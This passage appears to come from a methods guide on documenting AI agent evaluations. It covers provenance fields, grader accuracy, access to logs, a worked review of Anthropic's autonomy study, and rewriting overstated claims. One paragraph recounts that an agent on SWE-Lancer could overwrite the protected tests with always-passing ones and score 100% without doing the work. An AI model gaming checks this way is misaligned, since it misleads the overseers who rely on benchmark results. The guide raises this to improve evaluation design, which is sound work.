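*Datasheets for Datasets* is the main basis for the fields on source, dates, selection, collector and processing. NIST's draft guide to automated benchmarks asks evaluators to document what they want to measure, and STREAM asks them to report their grading method. Zhu and colleagues recommend evidence of a language-model judge's accuracy, self-consistency and agreement with people. They also ask benchmark developers to estimate how much known flaws affect the results. For eight of the ten benchmarks they assessed, the developers didn't acknowledge weaknesses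 in design or implementation. Kirgis and colleagues argue that companies should release logs by default when they release a model, with controls on who can read them.

The two fields without an asterisk go further than the published guidance. A datasheet's question about sampling is close to the field on how many runs started, but a publisher could answer it without mentioning crashed or abandoned runs. The field on intervention has no close equivalent in any of these documents.

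### Why there are two sets

The minimum fields are the ones readers need to interpret a figure. They can't interpret "a 60% success rate" without knowing which agent made the runs, on which tasks, and what counted as success. Whoever calculated the figure usually knows these details already, or knows that nobody recorded them, so filling in the fields takes very little time. It's reasonable to expect this even from a blogger with 30 runs.

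The fuller fields take more work, because somebody has to regrade a sample of runs or negotiate an outsider's access to private logs. That work would be excessive for a chart in a newsletter, but it is small compared with the harm a failing agent could do once deployed. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the burden of proof for a log analysis depends on its purpose, and the same applies to a provenance statement. The burden is higher for a deployment decision because the people put at risk may have had no say in it, and the developer who supplies the evidence may profit from a favourable result.

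Outside reviewers already ask for more than developers publish. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, it asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions METR expected its assessment to depend on. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers, though a regulator could ask for both.

People can fill in any form with vague phrases like "diverse real-world tasks". A useful entry contains something a reader could show to be false, such as a number, a date or a rule.

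### How to fill in the harder fields

"Human approval on" is too vague a description of the permission settings. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes how each of a coding agent's tools can have its own permissions, which may allow every use, require approval each time or forbid the tool. Claude Code, for example, is read-only by default and needs the user's approval for actions such as editing files or running commands, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026).

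Suppose a session has 70 file reads, 20 edits and 10 commands. If the default works as the Index describes, the user gets 30 approval requests. If she allows all edits in advance, she gets 10, although the agent does the same work. Anthropic's autonomy study describes the default as requiring approval for "each action", which would suggest 100 requests.

For a benchmark, the same field should list the files that the agent could change. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite the archive's contents without the password. Zhu and colleagues point out that it could replace the tests with ones that always pass and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

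The definition of success can matter more than any other entry. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), sessions by people a classifier rated as novices succeeded 15% of the time when success required hard evidence, such as passing tests or committed code. The rate was 77% when partial success counted and no such evidence was required.

The same study shows the value of counting exclusions. Anthropic left the 7.7% of sessions with no clear goal out of its success rates. A reader can calculate that counting them as failures would lower a success rate of 30% to about 28%. The study also leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity but does not quantify, so readers can't do the same calculation for it.

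METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) is a good example of how to report the grader's measured error. A language model estimated how long people would have needed to do an agent's work without AI, and METR compared its answers with 34 estimates by staff, 26 of which were for their own sessions. The model's estimates were on average within a factor of two to three of the staff's, and the correlation between the logarithms of the two sets was 0.83. Readers need both numbers because a grader that doubled every staff estimate would still have a correlation of 1.

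The entry should also state whether the grader was allowed to answer "none". Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however small. The results will then overstate how often things go wrong.

For interventions, the best entry gives raw counts. *Codified Context* (2026), which describes agents working on a complex codebase, reports 283 sessions, 2,801 human prompts and 16,522 agent turns. From these, a reader can calculate 9.9 prompts per session, or 17 per 100 agent turns. The first prompt of each session presumably set the task, which leaves about 8.9 later prompts per session. Some of those were probably new requests, so there were probably fewer than 8.9 corrections per session.

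The entry also has to define where each unit starts and ends. For the time an agent takes to answer a request, the University of Washington's *SyFI Trace Atlas* specifies in its notes which user message the measurement starts from. It includes time spent waiting for tools but not the user's pause afterwards, and warns that the figure reflects only recorded events. The same warning applies to interventions, because a user who fixes the agent's code in another program leaves no trace in the agent's log.

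Access to logs is usually partial. In Anthropic's 2026 pilot, METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford chose their own questions about how people use Claude. Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations, but only as counts and short descriptions of clusters of similar conversations. Anthropic paid for the analysis and withheld clusters covering 3% to 4.3% of the conversations, depending on the study. It also dropped one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading results.

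A statement for one of these studies could therefore report that outsiders chose the questions and drew their own conclusions, but not that they checked Claude's labels against the conversations. This kind of access does seem to protect users fairly well. Privacy testers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify people from the results and failed.

### A completed statement for Anthropic's autonomy study

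Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy provides very good information for some fields and almost none for others. The table covers the published post and its footnotes, and marks where they refer readers to a separate appendix.

| Field | What Anthropic gives | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Original source | Real traffic from its public API and Claude Code; an unknown number of API calls come from tests or simulations | Partly reported |
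| Dates | "Late 2025 through early 2026"; more exact dates for some Claude Code charts, but not for the API sample | Partly reported |
| Model version | No versions for either source | Absent |
| Scaffold and safeguards | Claude Code's default settings; little about customers' own agents | Partly reported |
| Target population | Agent activity on Anthropic's products, with a warning that the API sample may not match the distribution of deployments | Reported |
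| Selection | Random tool calls from the API; for charts of user experience, people who joined Claude Code after 19 September 2025 | Reported |
| Runs | Sample sizes; no count of the clusters that it dropped for being too small | Partly reported |
| Grader | Claude made the classifications; the appendix has the prompts | Reported |
| Intervention | Interruptions per turn; no definition of "interventions" per session; the appendix has definitions for human involvement | Partly reported |
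| Collector and funding | Anthropic, with 20 named authors, studying its own products; no separate statement on funding | Partly reported |
| Grader's measured error | The direction of Claude's errors on human involvement, but no error rates; the post refers to the appendix for validation | Partly reported |
| Processing and merging | Separate results for the two sources; how it smoothed charts and combined some clusters by hand | Reported |
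| Access to logs | No outside access; privacy rules also stopped its own researchers from inspecting the data by hand | Absent |
| Known gaps | A detailed list of limitations, mostly without estimates of their size | Reported |

The entries on target population and known gaps are much better than those of most of the benchmarks Zhu and colleagues assessed. The model versions are missing, so the study is unsuitable for comparing releases of Claude.

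The study can miss rare dangers. Anthropic removed any cluster with too few tool calls or customers, so a dangerous use by a handful of customers wouldn't appear. Its chart of risk and autonomy also plots the average for each cluster, which can hide a dangerous call. If 99 calls score 1 for risk and one scores 10, the average is 1.09. An assessor can cite the chart as evidence that some risky and autonomous uses exist, but not that there are no others.

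Completing the statement also reveals a discrepancy. In the main text, 73% of tool calls appear to have a human in the loop, and 80% come from agents that appear to have at least one safeguard. But a footnote gives 80% as the upper bound on calls with direct human oversight. The footnote may use a different definition or the wrong number. Until Anthropic clarifies this, an assessor should quote the 73% in the main text's wording and mention the footnote.

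### Rewrite a claim that goes too far

In this invented example, an assessment claims that "agents need human help in 12% of tasks". The claim is based on one company's logs of one coding agent, Model A, from May 2026. The company's staff started 2,300 sessions, and 2,000 have complete logs. Users interrupted the agent at least once in 240 of those 2,000 sessions, or 12%.

| Words in the claim | What the data support |
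|---|---|
| "Agents" | One version of one coding agent, at one company |
| "need" | Users interrupted; nobody tested whether the agent would have failed otherwise |
| "human help" | Interruptions only, which include users who had changed their minds |
| "12%" | 12% of sessions with complete logs; between 10% and 23% of all sessions |
| "tasks" | Sessions, each of which may contain several tasks |

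The limits in the fourth row assume that users interrupted none or all of the 300 sessions without complete logs (240/2,300 and 540/2,300). A version that fits the data would be:

> In May 2026, users at one company interrupted the coding agent Model A at least once in 240 of 2,000 sessions with complete logs (12%). Another 300 sessions lack complete logs, so the share of all sessions with an interruption could be from 10% to 23%. The data don't measure how often the agent would have failed without the interruption.

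The full statement can go in the body of the assessment. It is too long for a summary page, but a short version can still be accurate: "Users interrupted one company's coding agent in 12% of fully logged sessions."

To justify the word "need", the company would have to run the agent on a random sample of tasks with and without a person, and have someone grade the results without knowing which ones involved a person. If the assessor can't find out what the 12% measures, the sentence should come out of the assessment.

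### Carry the original caveats forward

Assessors often first see a figure in a news story or online summary, which may already have changed its meaning. For example, jbredeche's *Research Study* summarises Anthropic's autonomy study as finding that users grant agents significant autonomy, "averaging 80% of tasks". In the study, 80% is the share of tool calls from agents that appear to have at least one safeguard. The summary changes the unit from tool calls to tasks and presents a measure of safeguards as a measure of autonomy.

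Quotation marks don't guarantee accuracy either. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) attributes this quotation to Anthropic, "You’re giving your agents way less freedom than they can handle," but the sentence is the blog's paraphrase. Anthropic wrote, more cautiously, that its results and outside tests together "suggest" that people give models less latitude than they can handle.

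An assessor can avoid passing on such changes in four steps:

1. Find the original study and check the figure, its unit and its dates.
2. Copy the words that qualify the figure, such as "appear to" or "at most", along with the number.
3. Add any limitation that could change the reader's decision.
4. If the original is unavailable, name both the summary and the study it cites, and keep the figure out of any calculation.

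An assessor might read in a secondary source that "humans oversee 73% of agent actions". After checking the study, the assessor could write: "In a sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API in late 2025 and early 2026, Claude classified 73% as appearing to have a human in the loop in some way. Anthropic found that Claude often overestimated human involvement, and Anthropic could not see reviews in its customers' own software."

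The other limitations to include depend on the assessment. In a report on hospital agents, the assessor should add that nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, but this matters much less in a report on coding agents. Details of how Anthropic smoothed its charts can stay in the provenance statement in either case.

Assessors also have to carry caveats through their own calculations. If 73% is an upper bound on the calls with visible human involvement, then 27% is a lower bound on the calls without it. Suppose an assessor applies this to a million calls with a 2% failure rate and assumes that failures are equally common in both groups. The result is 1,000,000 × 0.27 × 0.02 = 5,400 failures with no visible human involvement, which should be reported as "at least 5,400". The assessor also has to repeat the caveat about reviews in customers' own software, because people may catch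 some of those failures later.
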